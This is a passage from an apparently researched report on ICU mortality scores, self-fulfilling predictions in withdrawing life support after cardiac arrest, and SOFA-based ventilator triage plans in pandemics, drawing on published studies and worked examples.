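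The 2013 study supports the same conclusion. It also reported the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, which gets worse with either poor ranking or poor calibration. Doctors and models had about equal Brier scores even though the doctors ranked patients better, so the doctors' probabilities were probably less well calibrated.

*Prediction of poor outcome of intensive care unit patients* (1997), a small American study, examined forecasts extreme enough that they could justify refusing someone a bed. Among 236 emergency patients, doctors training as ICU specialists predicted a chance of survival below 2 percent for 27 percent of those who died. Twelve percent of the patients given that forecast survived. Emergency doctors did slightly worse, with 19 percent surviving. The MPM score made no false predictions of death, but it identified only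 2 percent of the deaths, which can't have been more than a few people. Like the Riyadh program in its early tests, it looked safe partly because it rarely predicted death.

Clinicians' estimates and severity scores each help correct the other's errors. Combining them raised the AUC to between 0.80 and 0.83 in the 2013 study. In BioVent, it improved the ranking of patients by risk and gave less pessimistic predictions than the staff's estimates alone. Among the patients whom the BioVent staff rated as high-risk, those with a low SAPS II score survived more often than those with a high one. A doctor who expects a patient to die should therefore be less certain when the score indicates a low risk of death.

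However, the score isn't dependable either. *The Connected Intensive Care Unit Patient*, an analysis of a large American database, reports that APACHE IVa's predictions were unreliable for the most severely ill patients, for whom doctors would be most likely to consider stopping treatment.

A 2026 review, *Integration, challenges, and future of artificial intelligence in critical care medicine*, reports that AI models predict death more accurately than APACHE and SOFA. Evidence that doctors predict better than the older scores therefore doesn't show that they would predict better than the newer models, but a model could also outperform APACHE and still be less accurate than the doctor at the bedside. Only a comparison of their predictions for the same patients could show which is more accurate.

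### Good and bad reasons to override

The evidence supports neither general deference to the older scores nor every decision to override them. A good override uses a fact that the score lacks, such as the patient's response to treatment after the first day. A doctor who lowers the estimated risk of death because antibiotics began to work on the third day would do the same for another patient who responded similarly.

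The sepsis survey gives examples of worse reasons. Doctors put the obese man's risk of death 4.3 points higher than that of the man of normal weight, although O'Brien and colleagues note that research has not consistently linked obesity to worse outcomes. Doctors also added 8.2 points for being 70 instead of 50, even though APACHE II already counts age. Part of that addition may be right if APACHE II gives age too little weight. But a doctor who starts from the score and then raises the estimated risk because the patient is old may be counting age twice.

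Cancer is a harder case because APACHE II gives no points for an early-stage tumor, so the 5.9 points that doctors added for it could reflect real knowledge. But even with identical forecasts of death and disability, the odds of recommending limits on treatment were almost six times as high for the man with cancer. The doctors may have been thinking of the years he stood to lose to the disease, but his cancer was potentially curable and the case did not mention his wishes. They had gone beyond correcting the forecast to judging how much treatment his life was worth, and he should have had a say in that.

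Habit can be harder to see than bias because everyone in a unit may share it. In the American study of 153 ICUs, the odds of a decision to limit life support for Black patients ranged from 0.18 times the odds for other patients in one unit to 2.55 times in another. Small numbers may explain the extremes, and families in different places may have asked for different things. Still, it is hard to think of a medical reason why these decisions would be less likely for Black patients than for others in one hospital and more likely in another.

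One safeguard would be to make doctors state a reason for every override. This would expose some bad overrides, but it could also lead hospitals to ignore useful hunches. Doctors often sense that a patient is getting worse before they can say why, and some of their advantage over the scores may come from such impressions. Instead of ignoring a hunch, a hospital could record it as a number and later check how often such hunches were right. The check works best when the doctor continues treatment despite a bleak score, because the patient may then survive and show that the score was wrong.

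A severity score only estimates the risk of death, so a doctor who respects a patient's refusal of a ventilator is not overriding the score, even if the patient has a 90 percent chance of survival. The danger is that the doctor has misunderstood what the patient wants, as often happened in SUPPORT.

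## Coma after cardiac arrest and predictions that cause the death they predict

When doctors withdraw life support because they expect a patient to die or to survive with severe brain damage, the patient almost always dies, and nobody finds out whether they were right. The death is recorded as a correct prediction, which makes the same forecast look safer for the next patient. Two studies from 2025 tried to estimate how often patients in a coma after cardiac arrest die this way when they could have recovered. The risk appears to be very small when at least two recognized warning signs are present, but with fewer signs, some patients who could have recovered have probably died.

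A *self-fulfilling prediction*, or self-fulfilling prophecy, leads people to act in ways that make the predicted outcome more likely. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) also applies the term to cases in which the outcome would have been the same anyway. Suppose a doctor predicts that a woman will die and turns off her ventilator. She might otherwise have recovered, or she might have died a week later, in which case the prediction changed only when and how she died. The hospital's records would look the same either way, so the doctor cannot learn from the outcome.

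In cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping, and lack of oxygen soon damages the brain. Even if doctors restart the heart, the patient may not wake up. Most patients who recover well regain consciousness within three or four days, according to *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026). The hard decisions concern those who remain in a coma after that. Few of them meet the criteria for brain death, and most of the deaths follow a decision to withdraw treatment.

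### Tests that almost never seem to be wrong

European guidelines advise doctors to wait at least 72 hours after the arrest and to rule out other causes of unresponsiveness, such as sedatives. They then advise predicting a poor outcome only if at least two warning signs are present. These signs include pupils and corneas that do not react, a severely abnormal recording of the brain's electrical activity (EEG), no response in the brain's outer layer when a doctor stimulates a nerve in the arm, and a high blood level of an enzyme from damaged nerve cells. *The neurological phoenix*, a 2026 review, reports that the latest revision of the guidelines formally recognizes a group of patients whose outcome is indeterminate and calls for observing them longer.

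*Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest*, another 2026 review, reports that several of these signs had a false-positive rate of 0 percent in most studies, meaning that none of the patients who recovered well had shown the sign. A worthless test would also produce that figure, as a perfect one would, if doctors withdrew life support from everybody who tested positive.

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, half would recover with treatment. A doctor tosses a coin for each and withdraws treatment from the 50 who get heads. All 50 die, including 25 who would have recovered. Of the 50 who get tails, 25 recover and 25 die. None of the survivors got heads, so if heads is treated as a prediction of death, the coin has a false-positive rate of 0 percent. Its AUC is 0.83, close to that of APACHE II.

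Real warning signs predict outcomes much better than a coin flip because they measure brain damage. The coin example shows only that a test's record of no errors is weak evidence of its accuracy when the people who read the result also decide whether the patient stays on a ventilator.

### What 38 experts concluded from the files

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked specialists what would have happened if treatment had continued. They began with 2,391 patients who arrived in a coma at an academic hospital in Pittsburgh between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left the hospital, while 340 were brain-dead or still unresponsive at discharge. The other 1,431 died before it was clear whether they could have woken.

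Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of the 1,431 because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The remaining 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The researchers included them because doctors might have withheld treatments such as dialysis without recording a decision.

Three or four experts, from a panel of 38, reviewed each case by video with the original scans and EEGs. Each then independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving the hospital alive:

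| Chance of recovery | All experts below it | Experts disagreed | All experts at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 518 (36.2%) | 686 (47.9%) | 227 (15.9%) |
| 5% | 988 (69.0%) | 373 (26.1%) | 70 (4.9%) |
| 10% | 1,228 (85.8%) | 185 (12.9%) | 18 (1.3%) |

Elmer and colleagues emphasize that in 64 percent of cases at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1 percent or more. The share of patients who would have recovered could be much lower. If each of the 227 patients in the top right cell had a 1 percent chance, about two would have lived, and at 10 percent each, about 23 would have.

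The 64 percent figure also depends on how many experts reviewed each file. If each expert has a one in five chance of being too hopeful about a patient who cannot recover, at least one of three experts would be too hopeful in 49 percent of such cases, and at least one of four in 59 percent. The 15.9 percent figure is a more conservative estimate because a single pessimistic expert is enough to keep a patient out of that group.

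The experts' estimates were consistent, but their accuracy is hard to check. When the experts saw 34 of the cases again a year or more later, they gave nearly the same answers. The researchers also included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome, and no expert put the chance of recovery for any of them at 25 percent or lower. But this was an easy test, because those files ran up to the day of discharge and would usually have shown the patient getting better. To check whether patients given a 1 percent chance of recovery really have that chance, researchers would have to keep hundreds of similar patients on life support and count how many woke.

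The experts may have been too pessimistic. They knew that the patients had died, and they had trained in hospitals where patients like these die after life support is withdrawn, so they had rarely had the chance to learn that a pessimistic prediction was wrong. Other features of the study could have made them too optimistic. Five of the seven answers on the scale were above 1 percent, which may have led some experts to give higher estimates, and the experts took part by video call and would not have to care for the patient over the next month.

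These errors could partly cancel out, but there is no way to know by how much, so we cannot tell from the study how many of the 1,431 patients would have lived. The study does show how much the experts disagreed, regardless of who was right. In nearly half of these cases, a family that asked whether there was any real chance would have received a different answer depending on which expert was on duty. Elmer and colleagues acknowledge that some families might still have chosen withdrawal after hearing the more hopeful answer, because they doubted that the patient would accept the life that recovery was likely to bring.

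### Similar patients in South Korea and Italy

In South Korea and parts of Italy, doctors rarely or never withdraw life support after cardiac arrest, so researchers can see what happens to patients with a bleak outlook when treatment continues. *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome* (Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used this difference to study 497 patients from two international trials. Doctors had withdrawn life support from all 497 more than 72 hours after the arrest, at least partly because they expected a poor neurological outcome.

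Only one of the 497 patients made a good recovery, defined as being independent in basic daily activities six months later, so judged by their own results these doctors look almost always right. To test that record, the researchers looked for similar patients among 1,220 Koreans and Italians. They used age, the time before the heart restarted and other facts to estimate how likely each person was to have life support withdrawn, then paired people with similar estimates and the same number of warning signs.

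| Matched patients | Good recovery after withdrawal | Good recovery with continued treatment |
|---|---|---|
| At least two warning signs, Korean comparison | 0 of 133 | 0 of 133 |
| At least two warning signs, Italian comparison | 0 of 69 | 0 of 69 |
| Any number of signs, Korean comparison | 1 of 298 | 55 of 298 (18%) |
| Any number of signs, Italian comparison | 0 of 166 | 43 of 166 (26%) |

Beyond the matched pairs, the Korean and Italian groups included 413 people with two or more signs, and none of them recovered well. By the rule of three, the true rate of good recovery in such patients is unlikely to be above 0.7 percent. Lagebrant and colleagues call the risk of a self-fulfilling prediction in this group negligible, which seems fair if the outcome that matters is a good recovery. But among matched patients with two or more signs, 15 percent of the Koreans and 25 percent of the Italians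 were alive at six months, all with severe disability, while everyone in the withdrawal group had died.

Matched patients with fewer than two signs recovered well more often than the paper's summary suggests. The summary gives 18 to 26 percent as the rate of good recovery among matched patients with an indeterminate prognosis, but those percentages cover all the matched patients. About half of them had two or more signs, and nobody in that half recovered well. Among the rest, the rate was about 37 percent in Korea and 46 percent in Italy.

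Those figures probably overstate the harm from withdrawing treatment. Half of the withdrawals took place more than 143 hours after the arrest, when the patient was still in a coma. The matching did not account for whether the Korean and Italian patients were also still in a coma by then, so some of them may already have woken up. The doctors in the trials may also have known about serious illnesses or test results that were not included in the matching.

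Another comparison in the same paper seems to point the other way, but differences between countries could easily hide the effect of withdrawal. Lagebrant and colleagues matched patients from the two trials and the two registries without regard to withdrawal, and 31 to 32 percent recovered well in both groups. One might expect a lower rate in the trials if doctors there had ended many lives that would have gone well. But the researchers estimated that about 88 of the 497 would have made a good recovery, a gap of only 3 percent of the 2,768 eligible trial patients.

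The two 2025 studies agree that some of the patients who died might have recovered, but they disagree widely about how many. Lagebrant and colleagues' estimate works out to an average 18 percent chance of recovery among patients whose treatment was stopped. In the Pittsburgh study, the experts unanimously put the chance at 10 percent or more in only 18 of 1,431 cases. The patients differed, since many in Pittsburgh died earlier or of organ failure, but that can hardly explain the whole gap. Probably the experts were too pessimistic and the matching was too favorable to continued treatment, each to some degree. On either estimate, it is hard to defend withdrawing life support on neurological grounds alone from a patient with at most one warning sign.

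### A model that becomes more accurate by causing deaths

A formula built from such records reproduces their errors, and it can add new ones once doctors act on its predictions. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) work out when the usual accuracy checks would miss the damage. They analyze a deliberately simple case in which patients fall into two groups, the mix of patients does not change, and the hospital has so far treated everyone or no one. The hospital then adopts a model and treats only the group whose prediction is above a cut-off.

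They define two properties:

- A model is *harmful* to a group if the group's outcomes are worse under the new rule than under the old one.
- A model is *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises after the hospital begins to use it. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, because it refers only to how well the model ranks patients.

Suppose a hospital treats patients with good predictions and not those with bad ones. The model is self-fulfilling whenever treatment does not lower the chance of survival in either group. It is harmful if its use takes treatment away from a group that would have a higher chance of survival with treatment. A hospital that used to treat everyone and now withdraws treatment from patients with bad predictions therefore meets both conditions if treatment raises those patients' chance of survival and does not lower that of the others.

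Suppose there are 100 patients in each group. With treatment, 60 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second survive, and the model predicts exactly that. The hospital decides that 20 percent is too low and stops treating the second group, and survival in that group falls to 2 percent.

| | Survivors in first group | Survivors in second group | Total deaths | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
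| Everyone treated | 60 | 20 | 120 | 0.71 |
| Second group untreated | 60 | 2 | 138 | 0.84 |

Before the change, the 120 deaths and 80 survivors form 120 × 80 = 9,600 pairs. The model ranked 4,800 of them correctly, because the patient who died was in the second group and the survivor was in the first. In another 4,000 pairs, both patients were in the same group, and each of these ties counts as half a correct pair. The AUC is therefore 6,800 out of 9,600, or 0.71. After the change, there are 138 × 62 = 8,556 pairs, of which 5,880 are correct and 2,596 are ties. The AUC rises to 7,178 out of 8,556, or 0.84.

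The 18 additional deaths make the model look considerably better, because it had already classed these patients as likely to do badly and would have been wrong had they survived. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, as it does here, without assuming unusually large treatment effects.

The original predictions in this example were correct, and a more accurate model would not have helped. The hospital mistook a poor chance of survival for evidence that treatment was not working. Van Amsterdam and colleagues illustrate the difference with radiotherapy for patients near the end of life. People with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so a model would give them worse predictions, but their tumors also respond better to radiation. A hospital that reserved radiotherapy for patients with the longest expected survival would deny it to those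 who stood to gain most.

A rising AUC can also be good news, depending on what the hospital did before:

| Earlier practice | New rule | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients with good predictions | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Treat only patients with good predictions | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients with bad predictions | Benefit | Harm |
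| Treat no one | Treat only patients with bad predictions | Harm | Benefit |

Real ICUs treat some patients and not others, and patients do not fall into two uniform groups, so a hospital could not look up its own case in this table. But the coin toss showed that the problem does not depend on those simplifications. Once doctors have begun to follow a model, its AUC partly measures how closely they followed it.

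### Why a model that stays calibrated changed no outcomes

A calibration check would have revealed the change in the worked example, because the model predicted that 20 percent of the second group would survive and only 2 percent did. But a hospital could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model had been too optimistic and lower the prediction to 2 percent. The model would then be perfectly calibrated, and the 18 extra deaths in each such group would look like the natural course of the illness.

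Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, survival in each group stays the same. The model's prediction for a group does not change, and calibration means that this prediction equals the group's survival under both the old treatment rule and the new one. Either the group's treatment did not change, or the change made no difference to survival. The researchers conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions.

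That conclusion is too strong for decisions about withdrawing life support. A doctor who stops treatment that cannot work is trying to spare the patient further days on a ventilator, and perhaps to free a bed, but does not expect to change who survives. A model that correctly identified such patients would therefore stay calibrated and still be useful.

Patients with two or more warning signs after cardiac arrest come close to this ideal, but only for one outcome. No patient in either group made a good recovery, so withdrawal did not affect that outcome, and a model that predicted it would have stayed calibrated. A model that predicted death would not have, because up to a quarter of the comparison patients were alive, with severe disability. Whether a calibration check detects a problem therefore depends on which outcome the designers chose. The data also do not record what each patient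 would have thought of living with such a disability, and that determines whether the deaths after withdrawal were a harm.

### Intensive care scores that learn from their own effects

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the error can grow when developers keep updating a score. In its hypothetical example, a hospital limits the use of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body and can take over the work of failing lungs. Because ECMO is expensive and can cause serious complications, the hospital decides not to offer it to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 percent.

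The model, trained on records from 2015 to 2020, gives patients whose lungs have failed after a stem-cell transplant a 9 percent chance of survival. For the next five years these patients do not receive ECMO, and they die. The developers then retrain the model on the new records, and the prediction falls to 0 percent. ECMO may have improved enough to save many more than 9 percent of these patients, but the hospital can't tell because it no longer treats them with it.

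Even the first exclusion could cause avoidable deaths. If the true survival rate was 9 percent with ECMO and zero without it, ECMO would have saved nine of every 100 patients the hospital turned away. But doctors meeting a family in 2026 would truthfully tell them that no such patient had survived in five years.

Predicting a bad outcome can also prevent it, if the prediction leads to more treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure in patients with a severe infection. Doctors give fluids and drugs that prevent the fall, so the prediction looks like a false alarm, and the model looks less accurate the better the treatment works. A hospital that judged both models by their accuracy might discard this one, even though it saved lives, and keep the one whose predictions led doctors to deny patients ECMO.

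General severity scores such as APACHE are open to both effects because they predict death in the hospital, whatever led to it. Cheng, Ye and Wei (2026), in *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, used two large American databases to build a newer model of this kind for patients with brain injuries and other neurological emergencies. They acknowledge that neither database records withdrawal of treatment consistently enough to separate deaths after withdrawal from deaths despite full treatment. The model may therefore have learned when American doctors tend to withdraw treatment, as well as which patients are sickest.

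Age could have this effect. Abboud, Jutras and colleagues report in *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* (2026) that each additional year of age typically raises the risk of withdrawal after a severe brain injury by 2 to 6 percent. Some of the extra deaths among older patients result from those decisions, but a model trained on deaths alone would attribute them all to age. A doctor who stopped treating a 75-year-old because the model rated the patient as high-risk would be following the habits of earlier doctors while believing that the rating described the patient's physical condition.

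Cheng and colleagues say that nobody should use their model by itself to limit treatment, because about 70 percent of the patients it classified as high-risk at their reported cut-off left the hospital alive.

### Waiting before withdrawing

The most direct remedy is to continue treatment longer, so that patients who would wake have time to do so. Goetze and colleagues followed 101 people at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A third were doing well a year later.

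Some warning signs were much less reliable in these patients than the reviewed studies suggest. In the first week, 5 of the 29 tested patients who later had a good outcome had no pupil or corneal reflexes, a false-positive rate of 17 percent. By the end of the second week, the figure was 1 of 33. One of the 15 patients with two or more signs in the first week recovered well, and by the second week that patient had none of the signs. A doctor who followed the two-sign rule on the first results might have ended that patient's treatment too early.

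None of the 16 patients who still had two or more signs at two weeks recovered well. That fits the Korean and Italian results, though with only 16 patients the true rate of good recovery could be as high as 17 percent. The study also left out 39 people because their doctors had withdrawn treatment or they had refused it in advance. As a group, they had worse test results than even the included patients who did badly, so the study provides the least evidence about the people for whom withdrawal is most often considered. Goetze and colleagues argue that the test results make premature withdrawal unlikely, and their model gave 27 of the 30 excluded patients with complete data at least a 90 percent risk of a poor outcome. But the model was built on data from less badly affected patients, and even at a 90 percent risk, a few of the 27 could have recovered.

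Formal rules may delay decisions to withdraw life support. In one of the trials that Lagebrant and colleagues used, some patients went through a set procedure for predicting their outcome. Lagebrant's *Feasibility study of predicting functional outcome after cardiac arrest* reports that doctors withdrew life support from a little over a third of patients in both groups, but after a median of 141 hours for those who went through the procedure and 53 hours for the others. The comparison overstates the procedure's effect, because doctors more often had reasons other than brain damage for stopping treatment in the second group, and some of those patients were probably dying too fast for anyone to wait.

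Waiting has harms that the data do not show. Most patients who are still in a coma after a week will not recover well, and their families spend more days at the bedside hoping for a recovery. Some patients become stable enough to breathe without the ventilator. By then there may be no machine left to withdraw, and a person who would never have accepted life with severe brain damage may live that way for years.

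Delay also doesn't entirely remove the circularity. If every hospital withdrew treatment on day 14, doctors would learn who wakes before then but not who might have woken on day 20.

### Counting withdrawal as a separate event

Researchers can also handle their existing records differently. If they count every patient whose life support was withdrawn as a poor outcome, they assume that the doctors were always right. If they count all of these patients as possible recoveries, the share of good outcomes in Pittsburgh could be anywhere from 26 to 86 percent, a range too wide to be useful. If they leave these patients out, they lose the sickest, and the remaining group is healthier than the patients whose outcomes doctors will need to predict.

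Shen, Elmer and Chen (2023), in *Neurological Prognostication of Post-Cardiac-Arrest Coma Patients Using EEG Data*, tried a fourth approach on data from 922 patients. Their models treat waking, withdrawal of treatment, and death from other causes as three events, only one of which can happen first. If a patient's treatment stopped on day five, the models use the fact that she had neither woken nor died by then and assume nothing about what would have happened afterward. For a new patient, they estimate the chance of waking if nobody withdraws treatment. Shen and colleagues leave the predicted chance of withdrawal out of this estimate because it would only forecast what earlier doctors would have done.

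This misrepresents the data less than the other options do, but it can't show what would have happened to the patients whose treatment was withdrawn if it had continued. Suppose 100 patients have the same EEG and medical history. Doctors withdraw treatment from 60, and of the other 40, ten wake and 30 die. The model estimates a 25 percent chance of waking. If the 60 were no different from the 40, 15 of them would have woken with continued treatment. If the doctors noticed something that the records left out and withdrew treatment only from hopeless cases, none of the 60 would have woken, and the true rate for the whole group was 10 percent. The records are identical in both cases, so a larger database would not settle which is true.

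*Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, a 2026 article, suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that an earlier prediction may have influenced. This would slow the kind of spiral in the ECMO example, but it would also reduce the effective amount of data, mostly for patients with the worst predictions. Developers would need a record of which doctors had seen a prediction and acted on it. The British head injury study suggests that this information is hard to obtain even when researchers look for it.

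### Evidence from places that rarely withdraw, and from trials

Lagebrant and colleagues' study is more informative than expert opinion because it fills the gap with real outcomes from South Korea and Italy. Differences between the countries limit the study. The heart was the presumed cause of the arrest in 91 percent of the trial patients but only 65 percent of the comparison group. Few Korean or Italian patients resembled those most likely to have life support withdrawn, so the estimates for those patients are based on few cases. Elmer and colleagues add that doctors who aren't allowed to withdraw treatment can still provide less of it when they think it is useless. If that happened, some predictions of death in these countries were self-fulfilling too, and even the reassuring result for patients with two warning signs could be slightly too pessimistic.

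Other countries could not easily copy the practice just to get better data, because many people would refuse treatment that was likely to leave them alive with a poor outcome. About 12 percent of eligible patients in the Korean and Italian groups survived with a poor outcome, compared with 4 percent in the trials.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues and Balcarcel and colleagues both recommend testing a new score in a trial that randomly gives some doctors or units its predictions and withholds them from others. The trial compares how many patients die or recover in each group, so predictions that come true only because doctors acted on them don't count in the score's favor. Such a trial would have revealed the 18 extra deaths in the worked example. But it takes years, during which treatment may change, and it can show a score's effects only to the extent that doctors act on it. SUPPORT was a trial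 of this kind, but its forecasts barely changed what doctors did, so it could not show what would have happened to patients if doctors had followed them.

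## Pandemic plans that allocated ventilators by score

In 2006, planners in Ontario wrote rules for an influenza pandemic that used SOFA scores to determine in advance who would get a ventilator and who would lose one. Many American states and hospitals had similar rules by 2020. When researchers applied the Ontario rules to patients who had received ordinary care, between a third and a half of those the rules would have turned away had survived. Hospitals rationed care during COVID-19, but there is little evidence that they used scores to do it.

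### The Ontario protocol

The planners' model predicted that influenza patients alone would need 171 percent of the province's ICU beds and 118 percent of its ventilators at the peak, when other patients already filled more than 90 percent of the beds. *Critical Care During a Pandemic* (Christian, 2006), the working group's report, told hospitals to first cancel operations, open extra treatment areas and simplify care. Triage by score would begin only if these measures failed, and would then apply to everyone who might need intensive care, with or without influenza.

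The protocol first required that a patient need a ventilator, or have dangerously low blood pressure and need drugs that a ward could not provide. It then excluded anyone with a listed condition, including cancer that had spread, advanced heart, lung or liver disease, severe cognitive impairment and some kinds of cardiac arrest. Some of these patients were unlikely to survive even with full treatment. Others might have survived, but only with more blood or days of care than the planners thought a hospital could spare. The planners doubted that age was a strong predictor and left it out of an early draft, but they added an exclusion for everyone over 85 because the people they consulted wanted an age limit.

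SOFA, which runs from 0 to 24, sorted the remaining patients into colors. Staff would repeat the assessment after 48 and 120 hours:

| Color | First assessment | After 48 hours | After 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red: highest priority | 7 or lower, or a single failing organ | Below 11 and falling | Below 11 and falling steadily |
| Yellow: treated if there is room | 8 to 11 | Below 8 and unchanged | Below 8, with a fall of less than 3 points in 72 hours |
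| Blue: no intensive care | Above 11, or an exclusion | Above 11, an exclusion, or 8 to 11 and unchanged | Above 11, an exclusion, or below 8 and unchanged |
| Green: does not need the ICU | No significant organ failure | Off the ventilator | Off the ventilator |

The cut-off of 11 was based on the belief that more than 90 percent of patients above it die even with full care. The reassessments limited how much any one patient could use. Christian compared this to a refugee camp during a drought, where ten liters of fluid might fail to save one severely dehydrated person but would have saved five or ten others who were less ill.

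In Ontario, doctors who thought the protocol was wrong about a patient could ask a central committee for an exception. The committee could allow a 48-hour trial of treatment, but overrides were permitted only in "rare and extenuating circumstances."

### One patient through the protocol

A hypothetical 52-year-old woman with influenza pneumonia needs a ventilator. Her poor lung function adds 3 SOFA points. Her slightly low platelets (140,000 per microliter), mean arterial pressure of 65 and creatinine of 1.5 add one point each, and her liver and consciousness are normal. Her total of 6 puts her in the red category, so she gets a ventilator.

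Two days later her score is still 6. She is now yellow and keeps the ventilator only if no red patient needs it. On the fifth day her score is still 6, which makes her blue. The protocol requires doctors to move her out of intensive care and give her palliative care, although her condition has not worsened since she arrived.

A man who started at 11 and improved to 10 and then 7 would be red at both reassessments and would take priority over her. This is partly reasonable, because a falling SOFA score is a good sign whatever the starting point. But severe influenza can take a long time to improve, and five days may be too early to conclude that she won't recover.

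### How many of the refused patients had survived?

Several of the protocol's developers tested it on records from two Canadian ICUs. Christian, Hamielec and colleagues (2009), in *A retrospective cohort pilot study to evaluate a triage tool*, gave it 234 patients who had received ordinary care. It would have refused or stopped intensive care for 93 of them, and 30 of the 93 had survived:

| Reason for the blue category | Patients | Survived |
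|---|---|---|
| An exclusion criterion | 56 | 13 |
| SOFA above 11 on admission | 12 | 3 |
| SOFA above 11 at a reassessment | 8 | 1 |
| SOFA 8 to 11 and unchanged at 48 hours | 13 | 9 |
| SOFA below 8 and unchanged at 120 hours | 4 | 4 |

The rules for patients who were not improving did worst. Thirteen of the 17 people selected under these rules survived, including all four in the same position as the woman with influenza. The Riyadh program's trend rules had failed similarly in Glasgow. Of the 11 patients excluded because their cancer had spread, five survived.

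The protocol did rank patients in roughly the right order. Of the patients it classed as red on admission, 94 percent survived, compared with 63 percent of the yellow and 25 percent of the blue. It would also have freed 568 of the 1,152 days that patients spent on ventilators, partly by moving recovered patients out sooner. Patients who qualified for intensive care used about 6.5 ventilator days each, so the freed days would have covered about 87 more people. If ventilators had saved more than 30 of those 87, the protocol would have saved more lives overall, even if all 30 survivors it would have refused had died. This is the strongest result in the protocol's favor, but it depends on there being 87 people waiting for ventilators.

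In *Pandemic triage*, the British doctors Guest, Tantam and Tantam (2009) called the protocol's criteria "not fit for purpose." They had applied the protocol to 190 emergency admissions to a 28-bed unit. It would have refused 32 patients on arrival and stopped treatment for another 29 by 48 hours. Of these 61 patients, 29 had survived and gone home or to another place of care. On admission, the protocol would have accepted 87 percent of the eventual survivors but also 73 percent of those who died, so the unit would still have had too many patients for its beds.

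The 2009 H1N1 swine flu pandemic provided a more relevant test of the Ontario protocol, which Britain's health department had recommended by then. *The Simple Triage Scoring System (STSS) successfully predicts mortality* reports that the protocol's exclusion criteria would have kept five patients in one British group out of intensive care, and that all five survived.

A much larger study undermined the cut-off itself. *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment in H1N1 pandemic planning* (2011) followed 10,204 patients in three ICUs. Of those with an initial score above 11, 59 percent died, well below the 90 percent the Ontario planners had assumed. The rule would have refused about 1,370 people, of whom roughly 560 survived. Mortality exceeded 90 percent only at scores above 20, which applied to 0.2 percent of patients. Among H1N1 patients with scores above 11, 31 percent died, but there were so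 few of them that the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 56 percent.

All these patients had normal staffing and equipment. Mortality would presumably be higher in an overwhelmed hospital, as the Ontario planners pointed out. But that would affect patients in every color category, and it would not justify a cut-off chosen on the grounds that almost nobody above it survives.

### American plans in 2020

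New York's 2015 guideline, written by a state task force, used the same three SOFA bands as Ontario's. In March 2020 the doctors Douglas White and Bernard Lo published a framework that many states and hospitals copied. It had no list of excluded conditions, so everyone who would normally qualify for intensive care remained eligible. Patients got points for their SOFA band and additional points for chronic illnesses likely to shorten their lives, and those with the fewest points had priority.

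Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, compared the SOFA bands in three influential plans:

| Priority | White and Lo | New York | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0–5 | 0–7 | 0–8 |
| Second | 6–8 | 8–11 | 9–11 |
| Third | 9–11 | 12 or higher | 12–14 |
| Fourth | 12 or higher | | 15 or higher |

In a severe shortage, only the first group would get treatment. A patient with a score of 7 would get a ventilator in New York but not under White and Lo's bands. In a milder shortage, hospitals would turn away only the last group, and a patient with a score of 13 would be better off in Maryland. These outcomes differ only because the designers chose different cutoffs on a continuous scale.

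### SOFA and age in COVID-19

A triage rule has to work before the patient goes on a ventilator. Robert Raschke and his colleagues in Arizona tested SOFA before ventilation in 675 people with COVID-19 pneumonia, using their worst measurements from the previous 48 hours. About 60 percent died or went to hospice. According to Healio's *SOFA score inadequate for triaging critically ill patients with COVID-19* (2021), SOFA had an AUC of 0.59 and age alone had 0.66. An earlier survey found that 20 of 26 American triage policies for COVID-19 used SOFA.

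ContagionLive's *SOFA Score Insufficient for Predicting COVID-19 Mortality Before Intubation* gives one likely reason. These patients were all in danger from failing lungs, and most of their other organs still worked. At least 94 percent scored 0 or 1 point for circulation, for the liver and for blood clotting, so half of the score's six parts did little to distinguish between patients.

The problem was partly specific to COVID-19. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* (Sherak, Sajjadi and colleagues, 2024) compared 2,648 COVID-19 patients at Yale's hospitals with 75,601 ICU patients from before the pandemic. Age predicted death better than SOFA in the COVID-19 patients (AUC 0.80 against 0.68), but SOFA was the better predictor in the earlier patients (0.74 against 0.63). Planners who had checked SOFA on ordinary ICU records would have found it reasonably good.

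Not every study agrees. *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction* reports an AUC of 0.88 among 320 patients at one Michigan hospital, and all the patients who scored above 11 died. However, only 111 of the 320 went on a ventilator. Patients are easier to rank when some are much less ill than others, but a hospital short of ventilators has to choose among people who all need one.

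SOFA also performed poorly in the largest test of combining it with age. In *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025) studied 7,660 patients who needed life support at 22 Midwestern hospitals, most of whom had COVID-19. In the ten hospitals reserved for checking the results, SOFA had an AUC of 0.54, and New York's three bands had an AUC of 0.51, barely better than guessing. SOFA predicted 13 percent mortality among patients under 40, of whom 5 percent died, and 14 percent among those over 80, of whom 31 percent died.

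They proposed adding age to the score:

combined score = SOFA + 0.26 × (age − 18)

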